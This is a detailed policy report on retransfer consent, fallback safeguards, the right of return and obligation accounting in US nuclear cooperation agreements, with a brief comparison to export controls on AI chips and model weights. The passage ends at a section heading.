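# Retransfer consent, fallback safeguards and the right of return in US nuclear cooperation agreements, and their use as a model for AI chip exports

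## How a US nuclear cooperation agreement is built

A US nuclear cooperation agreement is a pact with another government, or a group of governments, that sets the terms of civilian nuclear trade. US law forbids the export of reactors, their critical parts or their fuel to a country that has no such agreement in force. The pacts are known as "123 agreements" after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which contains this requirement. Like every supplier of a dangerous technology, the United States has to settle what it can still control after the technology has left its territory. A power reactor runs for decades, long enough for the recipient state to change its government, its allies or its position on nuclear weapons, so the United States writes its rights into the agreement before anything ships. It keeps a say over where the supplied items may go next and what the recipient may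 do with the fuel. Inspection must continue for as long as the recipient holds the items, and the United States may demand them back after certain breaches.

These rights may not give the United States much control. *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, points out that the main remedy for a violation is to ask for the goods back. The commentary calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to return them, or anyone to dismantle a working plant without the violator's help.

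The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements in force. They cover 50 countries, the authorities on Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Saudi Arabia signed a new agreement in July 2026, and its handling in Washington illustrates most of the process.

### Why civilian exports bear on weapons

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) gives the usual levels: below 5 percent for power reactors, up to 20 percent for some research reactors, and 90 percent for weapons, though a bomb can work with less. The same technology can reach all of these levels, and uranium enriched to 20 percent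 has already had most of the enrichment needed for weapons. For example, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching them to 20 percent removes about 965 of the other atoms, and going on to 90 percent removes only about 27 more. The centrifuges used for enrichment can fit in a small or underground site.

Plutonium is a second route. It forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns and stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can go into new fuel or into a weapon. US law classifies both plutonium and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material".

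IAEA safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) must accept them on all its peaceful nuclear material. In practice, these "comprehensive" safeguards cover only what the government has declared. Iraq and North Korea exposed that gap in the early 1990s, and in 1997 the agency completed the model for an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) counts 146 such protocols in force. Among the states with active 123 agreements, only Argentina and Brazil have none.

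### The nine criteria

Section 123a, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets nine requirements for an agreement. The table paraphrases them as they apply to civilian agreements; separate rules govern military cooperation.

| | Requirement | Partners it binds | New in 1978? | Followed below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards stay on supplied material and equipment, and on special nuclear material used in or made with them, for as long as the partner controls them, even if the agreement ends | All | Yes | **Yes** (fallback safeguards) |
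| 2 | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all the partner's peaceful activities, as a condition of continued supply | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | |
| 3 | No use of supplied items, or of special nuclear material made with them, for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose | All | No | |
| 4 | A US right to require the return of supplied material and equipment, and special nuclear material made with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive or terminates or abrogates an IAEA safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes | **Yes** (right of return) |
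| 5 | No transfer to unauthorised persons, or beyond the partner's jurisdiction or control, without US consent | All | No | **Yes** (retransfer consent) |
| 6 | Adequate physical security | All | No | |
| 7 | No enrichment or reprocessing of US-linked material without prior US approval; the same for other changes to plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent and irradiated material | All | Yes | **Yes** (consent to enrichment and reprocessing) |
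| 8 | Storage of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent only in facilities the United States has approved in advance | All | Yes | |
| 9 | Special nuclear material and facilities that the partner makes by using sensitive US nuclear technology carry all these requirements | All | Yes | |

The statute requires a guarantee that safeguards will continue after the agreement ends, but it does not explicitly require fallback safeguards. The IAEA may not always be there to apply safeguards, so fallback safeguards provide for inspection by the supplier or under some other agreed arrangement.

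Only two of the nine requirements are limited to agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states: safeguards across the partner's whole civilian programme, and the right of return. An agreement with China or Russia can omit both, but it must still ban military use. The Arms Control Association's summary is misleading on this last point because it exempts nuclear-weapon states from the ban, whereas the exception in the U.S. Code covers only agreements for military cooperation.

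The 1978 column refers to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which rewrote the section. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* (2014), the act added six of the nine requirements and kept the other three with changes. Retransfer consent was among those three, so the law has required it for longer than it has required a right of return or a say over enrichment. The act also created the approval procedure for later steps such as reprocessing, and rules for cutting off exports after a breach.

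Congress could not impose the new terms on agreements that other governments had already signed. A supplier that wants stronger rights over goods already abroad has to negotiate for them, so the U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* required the President to start renegotiating the agreements at once. The U.S. Code's *Authority to continue agreements for cooperation* allowed cooperation under the old texts to continue in the meantime.

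### From negotiation to entry into force

The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Department of Energy, which must also concur in the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives its views. The National Academies' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Details* reports an average of 400 days from a first memorandum to entry into force, but a decade or more for some new partners. Saudi Arabia is among the slow cases, with first talks dating to 2012 according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023).

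The Secretary of State then writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with a classified annex. In the statement, the Secretary checks the text against each of the nine criteria and judges whether the safeguards and peaceful-use promises are adequate. The President must also find, in writing, that carrying out the agreement will benefit US defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.

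Since 2020, if a partner has no Additional Protocol, the President may not send Congress the assessment until 90 days after reporting why the agreement would serve US security and would not contribute to proliferation. Kerr and Nikitin note an exception for governments that already had an agreement in force in June 2019. The requirement is procedural, and the Trump administration met it for Saudi Arabia with a report in November 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the Saudi assessment acknowledges that the crown prince made "concerning public statements" about matching an Iranian bomb and that the kingdom lacks comprehensive export control regulations. The lack of regulations matters for retransfer because a government can hardly keep a promise about re-exports if it has no means of policing them.

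Congress next has 90 days of "continuous session", formally 30 days of consultation with the two foreign affairs committees and then 60 days before the whole Congress. Weekends count. Adjournments of more than three days under a concurrent resolution do not, and a final adjournment resets the clock. What happens at the end depends on the kind of agreement:

- A **non-exempt** agreement meets all the criteria that apply to it. It may take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval.
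- An **exempt** agreement lacks at least one of them, because the President has found that including it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. It cannot take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval.

The difference determines whether an agreement's supporters or its opponents must win votes in Congress. Before 1985, Congress could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* cast doubt on such vetoes, and Congress amended the section to require a joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a non-exempt agreement may in effect need two-thirds of both chambers.

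The Saudi agreement was non-exempt and reached Congress on 24 August 2026. Opponents, including two Democratic senators, called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate voted 50-49 against taking up their resolution to block it (Inquisitr, *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49*, 2026), which left the agreement on course to take effect on 14 December. Congress can still attach conditions through ordinary legislation. It did so with the China agreement in 1985, and nuclear trade under that agreement could not begin until 1998.

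Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt, including India's, even though India has nuclear weapons, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not have safeguards on its whole programme. Congress dealt with India separately. The Hyde Act of 2006 allowed the President to waive several requirements for India, and a second law approved the agreement in 2008.

### Licences and later approvals

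An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it; no US company has sold India a reactor since 2008, for example. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must check it against criteria that largely repeat those of Section 123, including safeguards, no explosive use and no retransfer without consent. The licensing provision, published on GovInfo, also requires the Secretary of State to address how far the partner has kept to its agreement. These checks give the United States regular opportunities to withhold supply, at least while the recipient still wants US exports. If the commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can authorise it by executive order, subject to another 60 days of congressional review.

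The rights that matter after delivery work through a different procedure. Suppose the recipient wants to ship used fuel to a third country. It needs US consent, and the formal act by which Washington gives it is a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lays out the steps:

1. The Secretary of Energy obtains the agreement of the Secretary of State and consults the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
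2. If any of the four thinks the step "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department prepares a new assessment statement, normally within 60 days.
3. The Secretary of Energy publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a finding that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security".
4. At least 15 days pass before the arrangement takes effect.

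The rules are stricter for reprocessing. The Secretary of Energy must send both foreign affairs committees a report giving the reasons for approval, then wait 15 days of continuous session. If the plant had not handled power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, both secretaries must also judge that reprocessing there will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the recipient could turn the material into a bomb. The United States first used the procedure in August 1978, for a shipment of Japanese used fuel to the United Kingdom. It can also grant advance consent to a whole class of future acts. The recipient then doesn't have to make repeated requests, but the United States gives up the chance to review each case.

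### Consent is not renunciation

A recipient needs US consent to enrich uranium that came from the United States, or that it used in or produced with US-supplied material or facilities. But the Atomic Energy Act does not require it to give up enrichment altogether. As the Arms Control Association explains, a standard agreement does not stop a country from buying enrichment technology elsewhere or enriching uranium from other sources.

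Washington has to negotiate for any further commitments. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, a commitment that became known as the "gold standard". A former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), recalled asking Saudi Arabia repeatedly for the same terms and being refused each time. The 2026 Saudi agreement leaves open the possibility of enrichment, subject to a two-year joint study and written consent from both sides.

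### Why AI chips invite the comparison

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until the model performs well. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can copy the trained model like any other file.

Chips, like reactors, can be exported for civilian use and still serve military ends for years after the sale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that tens of thousands of advanced chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. Some of the customers are also the same. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to build large-scale AI infrastructure with US technology. The Commerce Department already licenses chip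 exports, and commentators have borrowed nuclear vocabulary to discuss them. The blog post *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, for example, proposes safeguards against "diversion" of the chips or their computing power.

The nuclear clauses cover plutonium made in a supplied reactor as well as the reactor itself, and a chip clause might likewise cover model weights trained on supplied chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts that the AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration moved to rescind in May 2025, covered exports of both chips and model weights. Unlike plutonium, however, weights can be copied, and chips can be rented over a network to users on another continent. The Carnegie Endowment gave such remote access as its reason for doubting that limits on exports of that size would be practical.

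## Which material and equipment the clauses follow

A reactor may burn uranium from several countries at once, and the plutonium it produces cannot be physically traced to one country's fuel. US rights over that plutonium therefore depend on accounting rules that the United States and its partner agree on in advance.

Material that carries a supplier's conditions is "obligated" to that supplier. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts nuclear material as US-obligated if the United States exported it, or if it is special nuclear material produced abroad with US-supplied material or reactors. Plutonium can therefore be US-obligated even if it has never been in the United States.

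### How an obligation arises

Section 123 creates obligations when the United States supplies material or equipment or transfers sensitive know-how, and when supplied items are used to make or process other material.

Supplied items are the simplest case. The 1987 *Agreement for Cooperation* between the United States and Japan covers an item only if the supplying government has given written notice of the transfer. Before shipment, the receiving government must confirm in writing that it will hold the item subject to the agreement. The same procedure applies to goods that arrive through a third country. The agreement covers nuclear material, equipment, and the heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite that slow neutrons in some reactors. It defines equipment as a complete reactor or any of four large parts: the pressure vessel, the refuelling machine, the control rod assemblies and the primary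 coolant pumps.

Obligations also extend to material that the recipient uses in supplied items or produces with them. The usual legal phrase is "used in or produced through", and the two halves have different effects. Suppose a US-supplied reactor burns fuel that came entirely from another country. The plutonium in the spent fuel was produced through the reactor, but the remaining uranium was only used in it. Both the U.S. Code and the Japanese agreement require US consent to reprocess either one. The rules on retransfer and return are narrower. They cover what the United States supplied and any special nuclear material produced with it, but not the other country's uranium. This difference has little effect until the recipient separates the plutonium from the uranium. It then needs US consent to send the plutonium abroad but not the uranium.

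Transferring "sensitive nuclear technology" can create an obligation even if the United States supplies no material or equipment. The Japanese agreement defines the term as non-public data important to building or running plants for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. If the United States gave a partner unpublished centrifuge designs and the partner built an enrichment plant with its own parts, all nine Section 123 requirements would apply to the plant and to the special nuclear material made there.

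This provision has little to apply to in two of the largest partnerships. The agreement with Japan forbids such transfers. In his message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995), President Clinton told Congress that the new agreement with Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community, which acts for the EU's members in nuclear trade) did not provide for them either.

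### Dividing up the plutonium

When an operator loads US-obligated fuel beside fuel that carries no US conditions, the United States has rights over a share of the plutonium produced. This rule is in the agreed minutes to the Japanese agreement, which record how the two governments will apply it. The share is "the ratio of transferred nuclear material used in the production" to "the total amount of nuclear material so used".

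Suppose 60 percent of a reactor's fuel is US-obligated and the reactor discharges 200 kg of plutonium:

200 kg × 60/100 = 120 kg

US controls on retransfer and reprocessing apply to 120 kg, but not to the remaining 80 kg. Nobody can identify which 120 kg is covered, because it is a share of a mixture.

The answer changes if the reactor came from the United States, because the minute limits the ratio to material "not used in or produced through the use of equipment so transferred". For a US-supplied reactor, the ordinary rule applies and all 200 kg is US-obligated, whoever supplied the fuel. Read literally, the Japanese agreement treats a foreign-built reactor with a US pressure vessel or coolant pump the same way, because it counts those parts as equipment. The Euratom agreement, *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), defines equipment more narrowly, as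 a complete reactor unless the two sides designate something else.

Even for a complete US reactor, the conditions depend on whether it was exported under an earlier agreement. The Euratom agreement applies to such equipment only as far as the earlier agreement did. The United States and Japan undertook to draw up a list of older items. Items left off the list carry a shorter set of conditions: no military use, no retransfer without consent, and safeguards on the special nuclear material that passes through or comes out of them. So all 200 kg may be fully obligated, but confirming this requires checking how and when the reactor was exported.

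The ratio governs only some of the rights, and the two agreements differ on which ones. The table applies each agreement's text to the 200 kg.

| US right | Japan, reactor not from the US | Euratom, reactor not from the US | Either partner, reactor supplied under the current agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on retransfer and reprocessing | 120 kg | 120 kg | 200 kg |
| Right of return | No ratio stated | 120 kg | 200 kg |
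| Safeguards, peaceful use and physical security | No ratio stated | No ratio stated, and no need to track the particular material | 200 kg |

Where the Japanese text gives no ratio, the United States could argue that its fuel helped to produce all 200 kg. Japan could answer that only 120 kg was "produced through" US fuel. The text supports either reading, and the missing ratio matters most for the right of return, where a dispute is most likely. Euratom's negotiators avoided this problem by applying the ratio to returns as well.

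The Japanese minute applies the same method "for subsequent generations" of material. If recycled fuel makes 30 percent of a second non-US reactor's total load US-obligated, and 100 kg of plutonium comes out, 30 kg of it is US-obligated. Mixing reduces the US-obligated share from one generation to the next but does not eliminate it.

Read literally, the formula counts a kilogram of natural uranium the same as a kilogram of enriched uranium, although they contribute differently to plutonium production. Most new plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and most of the neutrons come from splitting uranium-235, which enriched fuel has more of. The governments evidently saw this problem, because in the same minute they promised to discuss formulas that would reflect these relative contributions.

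### Substituting equivalent material

Atoms of the same isotope are interchangeable, so the agreements do not require anyone to track particular atoms. The Euratom agreement applies the principles of "fungibility, equivalence and proportionality" and leaves the details to an administrative arrangement. If obligated uranium can no longer be identified after it is mixed with other uranium, the obligation transfers to an equal quantity of uranium of the same quality.

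The Japanese minutes provide for a more deliberate kind of substitution when the United States is the recipient. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States lets the IAEA choose which of its eligible civilian facilities to inspect, and the agency does not choose all of them. If Japan sends 50 kg of enriched uranium to a US plant that the agency has not selected, the two governments must make arrangements at either's request. Where practicable, these include designating another 50 kg at a selected plant as a substitute. The substitute must have "equivalent or higher isotopic content in the fissionable isotopes", so the United States could not offer 50 kg of natural uranium. The inventories that the governments exchange each year include the substitutes.

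Euratom's text also provides for international exchanges of obligations. A company with US-obligated uranium in one country and an equal amount of unobligated uranium in another could, with the authorities' approval, swap the obligations without moving either stock. This saves transport, and it need not weaken non-proliferation controls if the two lots are equivalent and both are under inspection. But it makes obligated material resemble money in a bank account, because the supplier has a claim to a quantity rather than to particular uranium. Laboratory tests cannot show whether a given lot is obligated.

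### When several suppliers have rights

Several countries' conditions can apply to the same kilogram of uranium. Suppose a Japanese utility buys Australian uranium and pays a US company to enrich it. Australia's conditions continue to apply, and the United States adds its own when the enriched uranium leaves for Japan. Each country then has rights over all of that uranium, not just a share of it.

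The claims can therefore add up to more than the total amount of material. In the example above, suppose that 60 percent of the fuel is US-obligated and 70 percent is Australian-obligated, and that Australia uses the same proportional rule. The United States then has rights over 120 kg of the plutonium and Australia over 140 kg, which adds up to 260 kg when there are only 200 kg of plutonium. The percentages add up to 130, so at least 30 percent of the plutonium, or 60 kg, must carry both sets of conditions.

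A recipient that wants to ship or reprocess those 60 kg may need two approvals. If another supplier has equivalent rights over the same material, the Japanese agreement allows the United States and Japan to avoid this duplication by agreeing to let that supplier exercise the rights. Under the Euratom agreement, the two sides commit only to promote talks among the governments involved and to try to avoid difficulties from overlapping obligations.

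### What survives the end of an agreement

Most 123 agreements have an initial term of 30 years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Section 123 expressly requires only the safeguards to continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the recipient controls the items. Whether the other rights survive depends on the wording of each agreement.

The Japanese agreement preserves nearly all of them. The controls on storage, retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment continue after termination, as do physical security, peaceful use, safeguards and the right of return. None has an end date. A particular item can still leave the system in one of three ways:

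- The recipient sends it out of the country with the required consent.
- The IAEA finds that nuclear material has been used up, is too dilute to matter for safeguards, or is practicably irrecoverable. If either government disputes the finding, the material stays subject to the agreement until they resolve the dispute.
- The two governments agree to release it. This is the only way out for equipment that stays in the country, and in 1987 they still had to work out how to tell when a reactor part was no longer usable.

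The survival clause has not yet been needed in Japan. The agreement's initial 30-year term ended in July 2018, but the agreement remains in force until one side ends it with six months' notice.

Under the Euratom agreement, safeguards, peaceful use, physical security and the controls on retransfer survive automatically, but the provisions on enrichment, reprocessing and storage do not. If either side gives notice, they have a month to begin talks on which of these provisions to keep. If the talks fail, the provisions continue to cover a quantity of material equal to the stock inherited from earlier agreements, but only to the extent that those agreements did. An arbitral tribunal decides about the rest, and the whole agreement stays in force until it rules. If the tribunal decides that the additional controls lapse, either side may require the return of the items concerned, subject to compensation.

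Kerr and Nikitin list April 2026 as the end of the Euratom agreement's initial term, after which it renews automatically for five years at a time. Unless there is a breach, the next chance to end it comes in 2031.

Agreements made before the 1978 act offer less certainty, because even whether safeguards continue after an agreement lapses depends on its text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists pre-revolutionary Iran, Israel, Venezuela and Vietnam as partners whose early agreements lapsed.

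### Whether the United States can find its material

A supplier that tracks obligations as entries in an account needs accurate accounts to enforce them. GAO reported in 2011 that the Departments of Energy and State and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not fully account for US nuclear material abroad. The agencies had no current inventory by country, facility and quantity, even for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), the materials most useful for weapons.

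The agencies had tried once to compile a full account of the highly enriched uranium, after Congress ordered one in 1992 and gave them 90 days. They verified the location of 1,160 kg of the estimated 17,500 kg still overseas, or less than 7 percent. US estimates matched the partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in 8 more the partners did not reply in time. The agencies reported in January 1993 that work to reconcile the differences was under way, but GAO found no sign that anyone had finished it.

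These figures do not mean that 16,340 kg had gone missing. Energy Department officials believed that more than 10,000 kg was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan and was adequately protected. But they were relying on their partners and had not checked the total against a complete set of foreign records.

This was partly because the United States seldom asked for inventory data. Most agreements let it request the data, but it reconciled its records annually with only five partners, and only one of those exchanged figures for each facility. The report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while Euratom's was a single page with one total for all 27 member states. Yet a 1995 US assessment had projected that operators in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the following 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would not be able to identify which European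 countries or facilities held Europe's share.

The US database of nuclear transfers could not fill the gap. Officials considered it an accurate record of exports, but they did not collect data on what happened to the material inside foreign reactors. The database was therefore least useful for plutonium produced abroad, which has no export record of its own. The United States could not rely on the IAEA either, because its inspectors verify quantities of material without recording which supplier has rights over it. The agency also keeps national inventories confidential unless the parties have agreed to share them.

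All three agencies generally disagreed with GAO's recommendations. They called annual reconciliation with every partner impractical and unwarranted, and argued that IAEA safeguards already helped to account for the material. They also warned that partners might ask for the same in return. For example, if the United States demanded figures for each facility from Australia, Australia would have to report on a few sites, while the United States would have to report on hundreds that hold Australian material. GAO accepted that reciprocity needed care, especially where foreign access to US sites could affect national security. But it stood by its recommendations and noted that the agencies had not disputed its main findings or produced a cost analysis.

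According to GAO, Australia exported about 13 percent of the world's uranium at the time and reconciled its accounts with each partner every year, so the burden cannot be prohibitive for every supplier.

GAO also looked at physical security, because the agreements gave the United States no specific right to inspect it. US teams made 55 visits with partners' permission between 1994 and 2010. They found that sites met international guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 were unknown.

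Some of the accounting has since improved. GAO's follow-up records show that the Energy Department completed an initial inventory of US-origin highly enriched uranium in 2013. An inventory of US plutonium overseas took longer, and a later audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), found that there still wasn't one. It also identified 11 sites with more than 3,500 kg of US-origin highly enriched uranium that US teams had not visited in over 20 years. That finding seems to conflict with the follow-up records, according to which the teams visited all the sites that held the largest category of US material "to the extent practicable given access concerns". The qualification may explain the difference, since a partner can refuse a visit.

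In June 2017 the Energy Department told GAO that it had begun to reconcile the plutonium figures and that the work would take several years. By then GAO had closed two other recommendations as not implemented, one for yearly reports from partners on each facility with weapon-usable material and one for a central database of US material abroad. The State Department had declined to seek access rights in new agreements because it did not believe partners would accept them.

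## Consent to retransfer to another country

Under every 123 agreement, the partner guarantees that it will get US consent before passing on nuclear material or reactors from the United States, special nuclear material made with either, or Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category of undisclosed information about nuclear weapons and about making and using special nuclear material.

Two kinds of transfer need the US government's consent. The first is "beyond the jurisdiction or control of the cooperating party", which normally means a shipment to another country. The second is to an unauthorised person, which can happen without anything crossing a border. Euratom counts as a single party, so used fuel can travel from Germany to France without US consent, but not from Germany to Japan. The company that sold the item has no legal say in the decision.

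Before 1978, the guarantee applied "except as specified in the agreement", so an agreement could itself permit certain retransfers. Greenberg (2019) points out in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* that Congress removed this exception. The change matters because later administrations used agreements to approve decades of retransfers at once.

### Export licences and the Part 810 control

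An export licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues to the exporter, covers the first shipment out of the United States. For example, one *Export License* allowed the American reactor company Westinghouse to export goods to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), South Korea's government-owned reactor operator. If KHNP wanted to send the same goods to a third country, it would need retransfer consent.

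Know-how falls mostly under a separate control, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. It covers unclassified reactor designs, technical data, training and other assistance. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ordinary power-reactor technology is included because the reactors produce plutonium as a by-product.

| | Export licence | Retransfer consent | Part 810 authorisation |
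|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Equipment and material | Supplied items and special nuclear material made with them | Nuclear technology and assistance |
| Movement | From the United States to the recipient | From the recipient to a third country or an unauthorised person | From a US person to a foreign one, with conditions on later transfers |
| Who needs it | The exporter | The recipient | The US person supplying the technology |
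| Who decides | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Secretary of Energy, with the Secretary of State's agreement | Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement |
| Is a 123 agreement necessary? | Yes, for reactors and fuel | Yes, the right comes from the agreement | No |

Part 810 authorisations are either general or specific. The Secretary of Energy has given a general authorisation for transfers of most technology to listed destinations, which numbered 51 after the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) added Thailand. Companies don't need advance approval for these transfers, but they must report them within 30 days of starting. Transfers to other destinations need a specific authorisation, as do transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to any destination. For a specific authorisation, an Energy Department laboratory reviews the technology, other agencies give their views,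 and the State Department obtains written assurances from the foreign government.

The rule on retransfers works through private contracts. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), a US exporter must have the recipient's agreement not to retransfer the technology unless the exporter first obtains the department's written consent. The recipient therefore makes its promise to the exporter, which is accountable to the US government. A wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender intended to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation.

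### How a request proceeds

The US Department of Energy's *Atomic energy agreements; subsequent arrangements* gives notice of a typical small retransfer. The Euratom Supply Agency wanted to send five irradiated fuel rods to the Norwegian government for neutron radiography, which uses a neutron beam to image the inside of an object. The rods held 7,448 grams of US-origin uranium, about 1 percent of it uranium-235, and 85 grams of plutonium.

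A request for retransfer consent begins with an application to the Energy Department. Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, the department should, where practicable, tell the applicant at the outset what information every agency will need. It must also identify potentially controversial requests early and set deadlines for the other agencies to give their views.

The other agencies then review the request, and the State Department must agree to it. If the transfer requires a proliferation assessment, the Energy Department cannot publish its notice until it receives the assessment or the 60-day deadline passes. For large shipments, the Energy Department must also ask the Defense Department whether security is good enough to deter theft and sabotage. Kerr and Nikitin put the thresholds at more than 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the five rods were far below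 both.

To approve a retransfer, the Secretary of Energy must find that it is "not inimical" to US security, meaning that it will do no harm. This is a lower standard than the one for the agreement itself, which the President must find will benefit US security. A 15-day wait begins when the Secretary's finding appears in the Federal Register.

### Reprocessing abroad and separated plutonium

The stricter rules for reprocessing, which include a report to Congress and a wait of 15 days of continuous session, also apply to sending used fuel to a third country for reprocessing and to retransferring more than 500 grams of the plutonium recovered by reprocessing. In an emergency, the President can reduce the wait to 15 calendar days.

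Some of these transfers must also pass the "timely warning" test for diversion, and how strictly it applies depends on the plant. In the table, an older plant is one that had processed power-reactor fuel, or had US approval to do so, before 10 March 1978.

| Transfer | Report to committees and wait? | Timely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Used fuel for examination | No | No special test |
| Used fuel for reprocessing at an older plant | Yes | The Secretary must "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions |
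| Used fuel for reprocessing at any other plant | Yes | Foremost factor in a required finding on proliferation risk |
| Up to 500 g of separated plutonium | No | No special test |
| More than 500 g to a nuclear-weapon state | Yes | No special test |
| More than 500 g to a non-nuclear-weapon state | Yes | Depends on the plant that separated it, as for used fuel |

The softer wording for older plants gave the Secretary more freedom to approve transfers to sites that were already in business.

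### The first test and the move to advance consent

Before the 1978 act, recipients asked for permission on a form known as the MB-10, which covered a specific number of used fuel elements. According to a 1979 law review note quoted by Greenberg, the government granted these requests "almost as a matter of course". Congress wanted closer scrutiny, and the House committee's report on the bill recommended approving reprocessing, at least for the time being, only for a compelling need, such as a severe shortage of storage for used fuel.

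The first test came in August 1978, five months after the act became law, when the Energy Department told the foreign affairs committees that Japan wanted to send used fuel assemblies to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The department approved the request. At House hearings that September and October, Carter administration officials promised to consider all such requests case by case.

The Reagan administration abandoned that approach. In July 1981 the President announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civilian reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. The following June the State Department said it would give long-term approvals to carefully defined programmes. Three sets of agreements put this into practice:

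- **Sweden and Norway, 1984.** The United States consented for 30 years to the transfer of used fuel to two plants, Sellafield in the United Kingdom and La Hague in France. It did not consent in advance to the return of the separated plutonium.
- **Japan, 1988.** An implementing agreement gave 30-year advance consent to shipments of used fuel to Europe. The plutonium's journey home was another retransfer and needed its own approval. The Energy Department granted 30-year advance consent for the sea shipments as a separate subsequent arrangement, which took effect in October 1988. The new agreement also approved reprocessing inside Japan.
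- **Euratom, 1996.** The agreement itself authorised reprocessing at facilities that Euratom designates. Greenberg writes that it contains no consent rights at all, but this goes too far where retransfers are concerned. The Energy Department handled the five fuel rods for Norway as a subsequent arrangement under that agreement.

Greenberg argues that advance consent is hard to reconcile with the 1978 act, because an arrangement written into an agreement is not "subsequent" to it. The act also requires the Secretary to compare the proliferation risk with the risk "at the time that approval is requested", and nobody can do that for a shipment 20 years away. GAO made a similar objection to the Japanese agreement in 1988, saying that no one could be confident of timely warning over 30 years.

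Supporters of advance consent can point to another part of the same section, which commits the United States to try to speed up reprocessing requests when an agreement already sets out the terms and conditions. Congress therefore expected partners to settle some matters in advance. But speeding up requests implies that someone will still consider them, so on the wording alone Greenberg has the better case.

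Opponents nevertheless lost in court and in Congress. A federal district court dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in 1985, ruling that it raised a political question courts should not decide. In 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block the Japanese agreement, although both the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had opposed the agreement. Greenberg concedes that Congress's long acquiescence and the courts' deference to agencies protect the practice. Of these two protections, only Congress's acquiescence remains, because the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024.

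Advance consent lets shipments continue unless Washington intervenes, whereas Japan previously had to wait for Washington to approve each one. The Japanese agreement makes intervention difficult by reserving suspension for "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern", requiring a decision at the highest levels of government, and limiting any suspension to the minimum scope and time necessary. The recipient gains predictability, which is valuable to a utility signing reprocessing contracts that last for years.

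### How often the United States has refused

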